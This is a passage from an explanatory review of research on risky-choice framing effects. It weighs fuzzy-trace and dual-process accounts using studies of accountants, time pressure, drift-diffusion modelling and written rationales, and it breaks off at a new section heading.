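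Fuzzy-trace theory also holds that people prefer to base decisions on the simplest representation that lets them choose, and that this preference strengthens with experience. In this view, relying on gist is a mature form of intuition, and people who are excellent at arithmetic can still rely on it. If the theory is right, careful calculation does not prevent framing effects, because an accountant who works out that both options save 200 people on average still has to choose on some other basis.

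Reyna and colleagues also gave the same people two choices in which one option is worth more on average. In the first, participants chose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. In the second, they chose between an 11 percent chance of $1 million and a 10 percent chance of $5 million. Removing an 89 percent chance of $1 million from both options in the first choice produces the second, so expected utility theory requires the same preference in both. The option with the $5 million prize is worth $390,000 more on average in each choice. Among students, 54 percent chose it in the first choice and 90 percent in the second. Among accountants, 55 percent and 85 percent did. This shift is called the Allais paradox, after the economist Maurice Allais. Fuzzy-trace theory explains it by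 the same contrast between getting some money and getting none. In the first choice only the gamble can leave a person with nothing, but in the second both options can, so people compare the prizes instead.

People with high CRT scores took the more valuable option more often in both choices, but the gap between the two choices did not change with the score. Reflective people evidently used the numbers when one option was worth more than the other, which is not the case in the disease problem.

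### Deleting the zero

If the contrast between some and none drives the framing effect, removing that contrast should remove the effect. Reyna and her collaborators have tested this by truncation, or deleting part of the gamble's description. The full gamble under gain wording is "1/3 probability 600 people saved and 2/3 probability no one saved". Without the zero part, it reads "1/3 probability 600 people saved". Both options now amount to saving some people, so people can't use the categorical gist to choose between them. They have to rely on the exact numbers, which give equal expected values, and should become roughly indifferent. Deleting the other part instead leaves only "2/3 probability no one saved", which emphasizes the contrast and should enlarge the effect.

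Prospect theory predicts no change when the zero part is dropped, because a two-thirds chance of saving nobody adds nothing to the gamble's value. Most people should still prefer the sure option. According to Reyna and colleagues, experiments have instead made the framing effect appear and disappear as fuzzy-trace theory predicts. Reyna (2012) also reports in *A new intuitionism* that deleting the numbers from the problem makes framing effects larger, which is hard to explain if the effect comes from how people weigh the numbers.

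The prediction also applies to problems other than the 600-person one, such as a choice in Marti (2018) between saving 9,500 people for sure and a 95 percent chance of saving 10,000. When the wording leaves out the 5 percent chance that no one is saved, both options reduce to some chance that some people are saved, and the theory predicts more gambling than under the full wording.

The truncation results are strong evidence against prospect theory but weaker evidence for fuzzy-trace theory in particular, because deleting words changes more than a category. A reader who sees only "1/3 probability 600 people saved" might suppose that some people survive in the other two-thirds of cases, which would make the gamble look better. Reyna's experiments on the "at least" reading show that the framing effect can occur without ambiguity, but they don't rule out that ambiguity plays a part when the effect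 vanishes.

A rival explanation relies on the fact that the standard problem describes its two options unequally. Under gain wording, the sure option mentions only people saved, while the gamble also mentions that no one might be saved. In samples of 906, 521 and 1,697 people, DeKay (2024) compared how often people gambled with a measure of how much more positively the wording described the gamble than the sure option. This kind of explanation can also account for the effects of truncation without requiring readers to think in categories. Under gain wording, deleting "no one saved" removes the gamble's only unfavorable phrase, and under loss wording, deleting "no one dies" removes its only favorable one.

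However, DeKay (2026) found in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* that an effect remained after the mismatch was removed, so unequal descriptions are not the whole explanation. This is in tension with Druckman's 2001 result, in which stating both halves of the sure outcome eliminated framing. It also weakens the idea that a reflective person could escape a frame just by filling in the half it omits.

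### Intelligence agents and children

A smaller experiment before the accountants study produced a more striking result. Reyna, Chick and colleagues (2013), in *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making*, gave 30 risky-choice problems in gain and loss wording to intelligence agents, college students and adults who had finished college. Jarrett (2013), in *Intelligence agents more prone to irrational decision making than students*, gives the group sizes as 63 students, 54 adults and 36 intelligence employees. The intelligence group was 77 percent special agents, 7 percent officers and 16 percent administrative staff.

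The agents showed larger framing effects than the students and were more confident in their decisions. The adults, whom the researchers had selected to resemble the students, were generally about as susceptible as the students and sometimes more so, but they were less susceptible than the agents. This makes it less likely that a degree or a few more years of age explains the agents' results. Other differences between people who join and stay in an intelligence agency and those who don't could still explain them, and the study included only 36 agents.

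*Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making* also describes a manipulation, derived from fuzzy-trace theory, that made the students look as biased as the agents. Because the students' abilities had not changed, this is good evidence that susceptibility depends on how a person represents the problem. It does not prove that the same mechanism caused the original gap, since two groups can be equally susceptible to framing for different reasons.

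The agents' results fit the claim that reliance on gist grows with experience, but the accountants' results do not fit it well. After an average of 11 years in practice, the accountants showed a framing effect only 1 point larger than the students'. Accounting may be a poor test of this claim, because the work demands attention to exact figures and might encourage verbatim thinking as much as gist. If so, the effect of experience depends on the kind of experience, which is a weaker claim than that framing effects generally grow with expertise.

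Research on children provides a different kind of support. Reyna and Ellis (1994), in *Fuzzy-Trace Theory and Framing Effects in Children's Risky Decision Making*, gave framing problems to preschoolers, second graders and fifth graders. The younger children attended to the quantities and showed no framing effect, while the older children showed one. We would expect the opposite if framing were a primitive response that education gradually corrects. The younger children may have been unaffected because they only half understood the wording, although their attention to the quantities suggests that they followed at least that part.

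### What accounting expertise could correct

The accountants were experts in numbers, but their CRT scores were almost identical to the students'. About a third of each group solved all three puzzles and a fifth solved none. Both groups scored well above the average in earlier studies. Comparing accountants with students therefore tests numerical training and professional experience, and only the comparison across CRT scores tests reflection.

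Even that test is imperfect, because the CRT also measures numeracy. Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, point out that researchers did not know how much of its link to good decisions came from numeric ability and how much from reflection. For example, one CRT puzzle describes a patch of lily pads that doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and asks when it covered half the lake. A student who gets this wrong may not have checked a tempting answer, or may have checked it but not known how to improve on it. If the students' rising framing effect is real, it could reflect either trait.

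Neither trait had much opportunity to reduce framing, because the accountants, unlike LeBoeuf and Shafir's students, never saw two descriptions of the same problem. Framing was no weaker in the second problem than in the first, so there was no sign that people had adjusted their answers to match, and the business problem showed slightly more framing when it followed the disease problem. The two Allais choices resembled each other more, and their order mattered a little. When people saw the choice between the gamble and a certain $1 million first, 51 percent took the gamble, compared with 58 percent when they had already seen the other pair.

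Participants may also have deliberated less because they were told to treat each decision separately and "answer based on how you feel at that moment." An accountant advising a client on a fine would normally do neither. The experiment is good evidence of how numerate people choose when they give an immediate preference, but weaker evidence of how they choose when they have a professional reason to work through the alternatives.

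Some training may help where general numerical skill does not. *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students* reports smaller framing effects among medical students and residents in Argentina after the training than before. Because the same people took both tests, stable differences in personality or background cannot explain the change. Practice can explain it, however, since people answering framing questions a second time may be more alert to the wording or try to match their earlier answers.

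### What dual-process theory can absorb

A dual-process theorist can accept that accountants are susceptible to framing, because someone who sees only one description of the disease problem gets no signal that the intuitive answer is wrong. The same reasoning would explain why the framing effect showed no trend across the accountants' CRT scores, and it is consistent with Stanovich and West's results on cognitive ability.

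High CRT scores predict better answers on other problems. *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* cites earlier work in which high scorers were less likely to commit the conjunction fallacy (judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone) or to ignore how common something is when estimating its probability. A careful reader can find the right answer to such questions from a single version. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (2026) studied 249 people on 250 inference tasks and 16 risky decisions, none of them designed to mislead intuition. High scorers chose more rationally, apparently by using the same processes as others more effectively. If reflection mostly helps people do what they already do more accurately, it would do little to make them question how a problem is described.

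Three findings are harder to reconcile with dual-process theory. The first is that the framing effect grew with CRT score among students. A theorist could say that deliberation sometimes builds a better case for the intuitive answer, but then the theory no longer predicts whether reflection will strengthen or weaken the effect. The second is the agents' larger effect, which raises the same difficulty but comes from a small sample. The third is a 2010 report of larger framing effects in people with greater working memory capacity, the capacity to hold and use information in mind. *Working memory capacity and the risky-choice framing effect* notes that this was a single study with a relatively small sample, and that most related research found the opposite or no link.

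The truncation results are a problem only for theorists who use prospect theory to explain where the biased intuition comes from. Dual-process theory does not specify the content of the intuitive answer, so a theorist could hold that it is "some is better than none". The remaining disagreement would be about whether this intuition is a crude default or the product of experience. The evidence from children bears on that question more directly than the accountants study does.

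Fuzzy-trace theory has its own weakness, because few patterns in the accountants study could have counted against it. Reyna and colleagues treat a flat relationship between CRT score and framing as support, because gist and reflection are separate, and a rising one as a sign that reflection can amplify gist. A falling relationship would have challenged the theory, particularly among people who saw only one description. Simon and colleagues reported something close to this in 2004, when framing disappeared among people high in both mathematical skill and need for cognition. The accountants had the mathematical skill, and those who solved every CRT puzzle still showed a framing effect of 25 points. But Reyna and colleagues did not measure need for cognition, so their results cannot rule out that the combination prevents framing effects when skill alone does not.

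## Deciding fast and deciding slowly: the time-pressure experiments

Researchers can assign people more or less time to think, which they can't do with professional experience. In *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision-making*, Guo, Trueblood and Diederich (2016) found in three experiments that people showed larger framing effects when they had only about a second to answer, as dual-process theory predicts. Other researchers have found the opposite with longer time limits and wordier problems. Both results can be right if framing works differently in the two kinds of task.

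### Gambles against the clock

Each trial in the first experiment began with a sum of imaginary money, such as $78. Two seconds later, two pie charts appeared. One showed a gamble with a 26 percent chance of keeping the $78 and a 74 percent chance of losing it. The other showed a sure option with the same average value, labeled "Keep $20" under gain wording and "Lose $58" under loss wording. The gamble looked the same under both wordings. Each of 195 students at the University of California, Irvine, saw 72 such problems under both wordings, once with a one-second limit and once with no limit.

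| Experiment | People | Time allowed | Gambled, gain / loss wording | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, imaginary money | 195 | No limit | 40% / 59% | 19 points |
| | | 1 second | 31% / 65% | 34 points |
| 2, real money | 13 | No limit | 53.7% / 66.3% | 12.6 points |
| | | 1.25 seconds | 49.4% / 67.5% | 18.1 points |
| 3, real money | 52 | 3 seconds | 57.9% / 61.7% | 3.8 points |
| | | 1 second | 51.4% / 65.1% | 13.7 points |

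In the first experiment, the instructions and feedback changed along with the deadline. Students saw "Respond Quickly" in the timed block. In the other block, most saw "Maximize Your Money", and they also learned their earnings after every choice. Some of the 15-point difference could therefore come from a stronger focus on money. The second experiment used the same goal and feedback throughout, but it had only 13 participants, each tested over four days. The third experiment best isolates the effect of time pressure because only the time limit differed. It included the 52 people who passed an attention check, out of 74 tested.

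These experiments compare very fast decisions with fast ones. Students in the first experiment took 0.6 seconds on average with the time limit and 2.1 seconds without it. Two seconds is little time for deliberation, and the framing effect without the limit was still 19 points.

### Where people look when time is short

Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson (2021), in *Time to Pay Attention?*, repeated the first experiment while tracking eye movements. Among 45 students, the framing effect was 12 percentage points with no time limit and 30 points when they had one second to choose. The whole increase came from the gain wording, under which the share choosing the gamble fell from 52 to 34 percent. Under the loss wording, it was 64 percent in both conditions.

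The eye movements suggest an explanation that does not require two systems of thinking. With one second to answer, students looked at only one option in 54 percent of trials, compared with 12 percent when they had no time limit. When they looked at only one option, they almost always chose it. The wording influenced which option they looked at first. Under time pressure, they looked at the gamble first in 32 percent of trials with gain wording, compared with 60 percent with loss wording. The charts used one shade of gray for money kept and another for money lost, so a student could spot a sure gain from the corner of the eye and look straight at it.

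The students also took the numbers into account. Under time pressure, they were less likely to check the second option when the first had a high average value, unless the first was a sure loss. Roberts and colleagues see this as a sensible way to cope with a deadline. However, they had predicted a different link between gaze and choice and arrived at this one after seeing the data. They also did not control where the students looked, so a student may have looked at the sure option because they already leaned toward it.

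Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, also found that a one-second limit strengthened the framing effect in a similar task, though they analyzed data from only 26 people in their first experiment. *Investigating the origin and consequences of endogenous default options* also reports that time pressure made people more likely to choose safe options for gains and risky ones for losses.

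### Deadlines that shrink the effect or do nothing

The best-known contrary result comes from Svenson and Benson (1993), who found that a 40-second limit on choices that included the disease problem reduced the framing effect. Guo and colleagues suggest that people given 40 seconds use different strategies from people given one second. Roberts and colleagues point to the task format, because time pressure has tended to increase framing effects in tasks with pictures and reduce them in tasks with a lot of text. People rushing through a paragraph may not take in the wording well enough for it to affect their choices.

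Some studies found that time pressure made no difference. In a preliminary test for *High But Not Low Probability of Gain Elicits a Positive Feeling*, 40 people made similar choices with either a four-second limit or no limit, and the framing effect did not differ between the groups. With 20 people per group, the test could have detected only a very large difference, and a four-second limit may not have constrained people much, since the Irvine students made their choices in about two seconds. *Intuitive Risk Aversion and Reflective Risk Taking in Gain-Framed Economic Games* forced people to decide quickly or slowly and found no effect on their choices. It used only gain wording, so it could not measure a framing effect, but the intuitive account predicts that hurried people would play safe more often. Gong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of four decades of research in which the effect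 of time pressure on risky choice varied considerably with the task and the wording.

### A mental load instead of a deadline

Researchers can also limit deliberation by giving people something else to think about. Guo and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Whitney, Rinehart and Hinson as a model for future tests. People chose between a sure option, described as either keeping or losing part of a stake, and gambling the whole stake. On half the trials they also had to hold a string of random letters in memory. The usual framing effect appeared with and without the letters, but people gambled less overall when they had to remember them.

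This result is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of dual-process theory. If people under load relied on the response the frame suggests, they should have gambled less under gain wording and more under loss wording. Whitney and colleagues still considered their data compatible with a dual-process account in which people use a shortcut to reach a satisfactory decision with little effort. A general preference for the simpler option would fit that account, but it is not a framing effect. In *Memory reflected in our decisions*, Corbin, McElroy and Black (2010) reported larger framing effects in people with greater working memory capacity, which is also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the theory.

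### A head start or a steady push

Psychologists often model a choice between two options as a running tally of evidence. The tally starts at some point and moves up or down as the person considers the options, with random noise along the way. For a choice between a gamble and a sure option, the tally at time *t* is

X(t) = z + v·t + σ·W(t)

Here *z* is the starting point, *v* is the drift (the average rate at which evidence moves the tally), and σ·W(t) is noise whose typical size grows with the square root of time. A positive tally favors the gamble, and a negative one favors the sure option. If the person must decide at time *t* and picks whichever option the tally favors, the chance of gambling is Φ[(z + v·t) / (σ·√t)], where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

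A frame could influence this process in two ways. It could give one option a head start by shifting *z*, as when the word "lose" creates an immediate aversion. Or it could shift *v*, so that each further moment of thought pushes the same way. Suppose σ is 1, the options are otherwise equally attractive, and the frame shifts either *z* or *v* by 0.3, upward under loss wording and downward under gain wording. The framing effects are then:

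| Time before choosing | Frame shifts the starting point | Frame shifts the drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 seconds | 45 points | 12 points |
| 1 second | 24 points | 24 points |
| 4 seconds | 12 points | 45 points |
| 16 seconds | 6 points | 77 points |

A head start stays the same size while the noise grows, so its effect shrinks. A steady push grows faster than the noise and eventually outweighs it. The same holds if people have no deadline and stop when the tally reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 1 in either direction, both kinds of frame produce an effect of about 30 points. If people become more cautious and wait for a threshold of 2, the effect of the head start falls to 15 points and that of the push rises to 54.

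Thinking longer can therefore reduce framing effects in one task and increase them in another. In the pie-chart tasks, a glance at "Keep" or "Lose" may make people favor one option, and a second or two of comparison may weaken that preference. In the disease problem, people read a paragraph and may go on finding reasons that fit its wording, which would strengthen the effect. That would explain why Svenson and Benson's time limit reduced the effect, and why Igou and Bless found larger effects when people spent longer on a decision.

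The head-start version fits part of the data well. In Guo's first experiment, the 34-point effect at an average of 0.56 seconds implies a starting shift of 0.33. By 2.1 seconds, that shift should produce an effect of 18 points, and the observed effect was 19. For untimed choices, the same calculation predicts 12 points in the second experiment, where the observed effect was 12.6, and 9 points in the third, where it was 4. The agreement depends on treating the whole response time as decision time. If 0.3 seconds of every response went on seeing the screen and pressing a key, the prediction for the first experiment would fall from 18 points to 13.

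A good fit would not show whether people have two systems of thinking, either. *A Dynamic Dual Process Model for Binary Choices* describes a model in which System 1 first produces a drift that depends on the frame, and System 2 then produces one that follows expected utility. Suppose System 1 moves the tally at a rate of 1 for 0.3 seconds and System 2 treats the options as equal. The tally moves by 0.3 in the first phase, and the effect then fades just as it would from a starting shift of 0.3. Guo and colleagues accept that a single process in which attention moves between features of the options could also explain their results.

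Studies outside framing show that the model's starting point and drift can both vary. *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* reports that a desirable outcome shifted both in people's judgments. In *Loss Aversion Reflects Information Accumulation, Not Bias*, people with different levels of loss aversion differed in drift but not in starting point. The time-pressure experiments did not test one task over the whole range from half a second to a minute. Doing so would show whether the framing effect falls, rises or does both.

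### Why slow answers are not necessarily careful ones

Some researchers set no deadline and compare people's fast answers with their slow ones. This is unreliable because people also take longer when they find the options similarly attractive. Guo and colleagues cite a 2015 critique by Krajbich and colleagues, who showed that researchers cannot tell from response times alone which choices are intuitive.

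The tally model shows how the mistake arises. Suppose everyone reads a problem in gain wording and decides when the tally reaches 1 in either direction. Half of them strongly prefer the sure option, with a drift of 2 toward it, and they choose it 98 percent of the time, taking about 0.5 seconds on average. The other half are nearly indifferent, with a drift of 0.2 toward the sure option, and they choose it 60 percent of the time, taking about 1 second on average. Quick answers will therefore follow the frame far more often than slow ones, and a researcher could conclude that deliberation had corrected an intuitive bias. But both groups decided in the same way and with equal caution, and differed only in how much they liked the sure option.

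### Delay without better reasoning

When making people slow down shrinks the framing effect, the delay may have made their first response less likely without improving their reasoning. On this view, the first response to come to mind loses strength if the person does not act on it, so any delay gives the alternatives a chance. In a 2012 experiment by Simpson and colleagues, a short delay reduced three- and four-year-olds' errors on a task with a tempting wrong response, even when a distraction kept them from using the delay to think.

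In an experiment with two options, a weakened first response is hard to tell apart from good reasoning. If the frame makes choosing the sure option people's first response, anything that weakens that response will make them more likely to choose the gamble. They will then look less biased whether or not they compared the options.

Psychologists tested this view in three experiments with 175 students, who chose between safe and risky shares of a piece of land. Sometimes the safe share was worth more on average, sometimes the risky one was, and sometimes they were equal. Students who had memorized a plan to "think carefully" showed smaller framing effects than students who had planned to answer spontaneously or had made no plan. If they were calculating more, they should also have been better at choosing the option with the higher average value, but they were not. Each group had only about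 25 people, so the experiments could have missed a modest improvement.

Extra time does not easily explain the result of one of the three experiments. Students who planned to think carefully took 8.5 seconds per choice, the same as students without a plan, but showed a smaller framing effect. Either they used the time differently or the instruction changed their idea of what a good participant would do.

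### Whether instructions change thinking or only expectations

People told to think carefully learn that the researcher values careful answers, and may report that they thought harder when they didn't. An online experiment with 3,667 British residents tested this by comparing common ways of getting people to think reflectively or intuitively. Participants answered five reasoning questions that had tempting wrong answers, then rated how much they had relied on reason or gut feeling. People given no special instructions averaged 2.24 correct answers.

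- **Answering fast:** Limits of five and ten seconds lowered scores. Compliance was poor, since people met the five-second limit on only 30 percent of questions. The limits also increased errors other than the tempting one, so hurried people were partly just making more mistakes.
- **Waiting:** Making people wait 10 or 20 seconds before they could submit an answer did not raise scores.
- **Being told to use reason:** People who read that reason leads to good decisions gave different ratings of their own thinking, but did not score higher.
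- **Training and payment:** A short lesson on common biases and payment for correct answers both raised scores without changing how reflective people said they had been.

Self-rated and actual reflection correlated at only 0.40, so asking participants whether they thought carefully is a weak check on whether an instruction worked. Some participants answered each question quickly and then had time to revise. Their second answers were better than their first, but no better than those of people who had answered once at their own pace. Comparing only the first and second answers would have made the improvement look like a benefit of reflection, when it only made up for the harm caused by the time limit.

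Unlike the disease problem, these questions have right answers, so the results may not carry over exactly. Lawson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their 2020 study of 1,706 people solving statistical problems. Fast thinking clearly lowered accuracy, but the evidence that slow thinking helped was equivocal, and any benefit was small. They argue that slowing down helps only people who know the rule a problem requires, and that others may apply a faulty shortcut more diligently. The results in their 2021 framing poster fit this pattern, even when the two versions of a problem appeared side by side. People told to answer fast were less consistent than people working at their own pace, and people told to answer slowly were no more consistent.

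## Having to justify a choice: the written-rationale experiments

Asking people to write down their reasons directs their thinking to the options, which extra time alone may not do. In several experiments, the framing effect disappeared when people wrote their reasons before choosing. However, Igou and Bless (2007), in *On undesirable consequences of thinking*, reported three studies in which more effort was associated with larger framing effects. The two sets of experiments differ in what people had to do, when they did it and how much information the problem gave them. None of these differences fully explains the conflict, and some of the evidence that writing removes the effect is weaker than it first appears.

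### Reasons written before the choice

In 1991 the psychologists Miller and Fagley gave people six problems similar to the disease problem. Half the participants simply chose a program for each problem, and the other half had to write a rationale before making a final choice. Those who only chose showed the usual framing effect, while those who wrote a rationale gambled about equally often under both wordings.

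In *Debiasing the Framing Effect in Younger and Older Adults' Medical Decision Making*, Woodhead (2006) attributes this result to people noticing, as they wrote, that the two programs were equivalent. This can only be part of the explanation, because people who see the equivalence still need another basis for choosing.

In Sieck and Yates (1997), one group wrote why their choice was the "smart thing to do" before making it, a second group knew they would have to write about their choice afterward, and a control group wrote nothing. On the disease problem, the framing effect was absent among people who wrote first and present in the other two groups. On a problem about scholarships, which Woodhead describes as a looser example of framing, the effect appeared in all three groups.

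In two other experiments, giving reasons removed the effect. Mandel and Kapler describe a 1994 study by the psychologist Kazuhisa Takemura in which people either wrote an open-ended justification for their choice in the disease problem or simply chose, and only those who simply chose showed the effect. In *위험결정에서 인지처리수준이 틀 효과에 미치는 영향*, a Korean article on depth of thinking and framing, Lee and Lee (2009) asked some participants to base their choices on reasons. On a problem about human lives, the control group showed a framing effect and the group that chose by reasons did not.

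### Listing advantages and disadvantages

Almashat, Ayotte and colleagues (2008), in *Framing effect debiasing in medical decision making*, gave 102 undergraduates three short descriptions of a medical choice. Some of the students had to list the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment before choosing, a more specific task than writing a rationale. The control group showed a framing effect in two of the three cases, but the students who made lists showed none in either.

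If the researchers divided the students evenly, each combination of wording and task had about 25 people, as few as in the subgroups that Simon and colleagues compared. With groups that small, the absence of a framing effect after listing is weak evidence that the lists removed it. Also, the researchers could test the lists only on cases where the control group had shown a significant effect, and those are the cases where chance is most likely to have inflated the effect. A new group would on average show a smaller effect even if listing did nothing.

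Woodhead's own experiment shows how much this matters, because she reported every group's choices. In it, 63 younger adults (average age 19) and 61 older adults (average age 77) chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery carries a greater immediate risk of death but better long-term odds of survival, and people usually choose it more often when they read survival rates than when they read death rates.

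Each person saw the statistics in three formats, always with the same wording. One format gave running totals, such as 10 deaths during treatment and 32 by the end of the first year. Another gave the deaths in each period, such as 22 between treatment and one year. The third gave life expectancy. Before each choice, half the participants listed the advantages and disadvantages of both treatments and the information that mattered most to them. The control group wrote about stress, dental care or physical fitness instead, so that both groups would spend similar time and effort.

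The table shows the share choosing surgery under survival wording and under mortality wording, followed by the difference in percentage points.

| Age group and format | Control group | After listing |
|---|---|---|
| Younger, running totals | 68.8% / 31.3%: 37.5 | 53.3% / 31.3%: 22.0 |
| Younger, deaths per period | 81.3% / 43.8%: 37.5 | 66.7% / 50.0%: 16.7 |
| Younger, life expectancy | 62.5% / 56.3%: 6.2 | 80.0% / 62.5%: 17.5 |
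| Older, running totals | 53.3% / 53.8%: −0.5 | 71.4% / 26.7%: 44.7 |
| Older, deaths per period | 71.4% / 28.6%: 42.8 | 78.6% / 38.5%: 40.1 |
| Older, life expectancy | 73.3% / 50.0%: 23.3 | 78.6% / 61.5%: 17.1 |

Woodhead concluded that listing worked for the younger adults, because their framing effects for running totals and deaths per period were significant in the control group but not after listing. But effects of 22 and 17 points remained, not far below the average for the disease problem. The reductions were 15.5 and 20.8 points, each with a margin of error of about 46 points, because each figure in the table comes from only 13 to 16 people. The data are consistent with a large benefit, no benefit or some harm.

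Listing did not help the older adults. For running totals, their framing effect was zero in the control group and 45 points after listing. Woodhead found this hard to explain but did not consider it worrying in practice, because the control group had shown no effect for the exercise to prevent. A difference this large would arise by chance about 7 times in 100. It may well be due to chance, but the statistical evidence for it is stronger than for either of the reductions among the younger adults.

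The two age groups may also have responded differently when asked to make lists. Woodhead observed that older participants often wrote about the experiences of relatives and friends instead of the statistics they were given. When asked which information had mattered most, they gave 1.4 items on average, compared with 3.3 for the younger adults. If listing works by making people look at the numbers again, it will not help people who write about a friend's radiation treatment instead.

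Woodhead tried to check this by scoring how relevant each person's list was, and found that the score did not predict who showed a framing effect. But her test could not settle the question, because she counted people as susceptible if they changed treatments between the three formats. Each person saw only one wording, so changing treatments shows a response to the format of the statistics, not to the wording.

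### Larger effects with more effort

In three studies, Igou and Bless found the usual framing effect. It was largest when people had the opportunity or motivation to think constructively about the problem ("substantive processing").

The first study measured how long people took to decide, as a sign of how much they were thinking. The second manipulated accountability, the expectation of having to justify a decision to others, to change how motivated people were to think. The third manipulated decision time. The results of all three were in the same direction, and because two of the studies manipulated effort, the finding does not depend on comparing people who happened to decide quickly with those who decided slowly.

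Even the first study is more informative than most comparisons of fast and slow answers. People who are nearly indifferent between the options tend to answer slowly, which usually makes slow answers look less biased. Igou and Bless found that slow answers were more biased, so this tendency is unlikely to explain their result.

They attribute their findings to the ambiguity of the disease problem. People read that 200 will be saved but have to work out what happens to the other 400, how reliable the estimates are and what a one-third chance means for a program that will run only once. Someone who thinks hard has to fill these gaps, and the wording influences how they do it. A reader of "200 people will be saved" might imagine a successful rescue, while a reader of "400 people will die" might imagine a program that abandons most of its patients. The more each reader adds, the more their views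 of the same program will differ.

The first study tested this explanation in a condition where the context gave people cues that reduced the need for constructive thinking. In that condition, effort did not enlarge the framing effect. This also helps to rule out the simpler explanation that hurried or unmotivated people miss the wording, because reading more carefully should then have enlarged the effect whatever the context. Still, the condition shows only that extra effort did no harm when there was little to fill in, not that it helped.

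Takemura's *Effect of Decision Time on Framing of Decision* reported the opposite effect of time. Among 114 people, those who thought about the problems for a relatively short time showed a framing effect, and those who thought for long enough did not. Igou and Bless's third study also varied decision time on a risky choice with gain and loss wording, so extra time cannot have the same effect on all such problems. Svenson and Benson's result with a 40-second limit agrees with Igou and Bless's.

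### What the differences between the experiments can explain

The experiments differ in whether people consider both options or defend one. Listing the disadvantages of the sure option should lead a reader of "200 saved" to think of the 400 who die, while defending a choice may only reinforce it. Even so, considering both options seems neither necessary nor sufficient to remove the framing effect. Sieck and Yates asked people to argue for a single choice, and the effect disappeared on the disease problem. Woodhead's older adults had to consider both treatments and still showed a framing effect. People who write lists can also begin with whatever the wording has brought to mind. The carbon tax experiment discussed later tests what happens when researchers prescribe the order of reasons.

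Timing has better support, because Sieck and Yates varied it within one experiment. They found that writing an explanation protected people from the framing effect only when they wrote it before choosing. People who expected to write about their choice afterward still showed the effect, even though they had a motive to think carefully. Igou and Bless's accountable participants also expected to justify themselves, and they showed a larger effect.

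The timing account has two weaknesses. First, it rests on the absence of a significant effect in one group, as Smith and Levin's result did, and writing first made no apparent difference on the scholarship problem. Second, written rationales also did not reduce framing in LeBoeuf and Shafir's experiment.

The remaining difference is whether the options are clear or incomplete. Igou and Bless's account predicts that effort will strengthen framing effects mainly when a problem leaves out a lot of information. Mandel's work on the "at least" reading shows that how people fill these gaps can change the result. Mandel and Kapler add that the minority who took the numbers as maximums showed a *reversed* effect. Further thought will enlarge the framing effect if it leads more people to settle on "at least", and may shrink it if more settle on "exactly".

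Incomplete options cannot explain the whole conflict, because Miller and Fagley, Takemura, and Sieck and Yates all found that writing removed the framing effect on the disease problem or similar problems. These problems leave out as much information as any in this research. If Igou and Bless are right about ambiguity, writing a rationale must do something other than add effort. It may make people look for reasons they could defend on paper, which are easier to find in the numbers than in an imagined rescue. A direct test would have some people write before choosing, some write afterward and some only take their time, and would give each group both complete and incomplete versions of the same problem. Because the studies that asked for lists had small samples, it is also possible that writing reduces framing a little and that some researchers mistook a smaller effect for none.

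### Wording that changes how much people think

All these experiments treat effort as something the researcher adds after choosing a frame. In *Effects of attribute framing on cognitive processing and evaluation*, Kuvaas and Selart (2004) found evidence that the frame itself influences how thoroughly people process information. They asked 73 students at a Norwegian business school to imagine managing a student organization. A project team wanted another 50,000 kroner for an event that was five weeks late and had already received 200,000. One group read that seven of the team's last ten projects had been successful, and another that three of the last ten had been unsuccessful. A third group read nothing about the team's record. The record appeared early in the scenario, so it could affect how people read the rest.

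After the students decided, the researchers tested their memory of the scenario with ten questions, such as how many members the organization had. Students who had read about failures averaged 7.93 out of 10, compared with 6.43 for those who had read about successes. Better recall is a reasonable sign of more thorough processing, and in another study with the same test, people high in need for cognition also remembered more. The two groups reported no difference in how analytically they had thought. Kuvaas and Selart suggest that this may be because people want to appear careful or cannot judge how much they processed.

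Kuvaas and Selart also concluded that negative wording made people less confident, but their measure was each person's stated certainty minus their accuracy. Adding average accuracy to the average of this measure gives a certainty of about 76 percent for the students who read about failures and 71 percent for those who read about successes. Negative wording made students less overconfident because they remembered more, and the measure adds little to the evidence from recall. The researchers also compared recall only between the two groups that knew the team's record, so their result does not show whether bad news made people think more or good news made them think less.

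On a nine-point scale, the students' judgment of the situation averaged 5.48 in the group with no record, 7.76 in the success group and 4.42 in the failure group. Positive wording raised the average by 2.28 points, and negative wording lowered it by 1.06. Kuvaas and Selart take this difference as a sign that people who process information more thoroughly are less susceptible to framing.

That conclusion is uncertain because the comparison group did not know the team's record. Seven successes in ten may be good news however it is described. If a neutral statement of the record would have raised the average by 0.6 points, the two wordings would have shifted judgments by equal amounts in opposite directions. Kuvaas and Selart mention that prior expectations about success rates could have affected the result, and that some students may have read the positive version as a sales pitch.

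Kuvaas and Selart do not claim that effort always helps. Their scenario was nearly a page long, so a careful reader could weigh the team's record against the delay, the budget and the turnover of members. A label such as "80% lean" comes with little else to consider, and they expect that thinking harder about it would produce more associations that match the label. This partly agrees with Igou and Bless, although Kuvaas and Selart describe their own scenario as unusually ambiguous and still expect effort to help with it. The two positions are compatible if what matters is whether a person has relevant facts besides the frame to consider.

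If negative wording already makes people think more, asking them to reflect should change their answers mainly when the wording is positive. Woodhead's younger adults fit this prediction for running totals. Listing cut the share choosing surgery from 69 to 53 percent under survival wording and left it at 31 percent under mortality wording. For deaths per period, listing lowered the share by about 15 points under survival wording and raised it by 6 under mortality wording. The eye-tracking experiment by Roberts and colleagues also fits, since a one-second time limit changed choices under gain wording but not under loss wording. Woodhead's older adults do not fit, because their choices for running totals shifted under both wordings, and shifted more under mortality wording.

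## Choosing in a foreign language or at a distance

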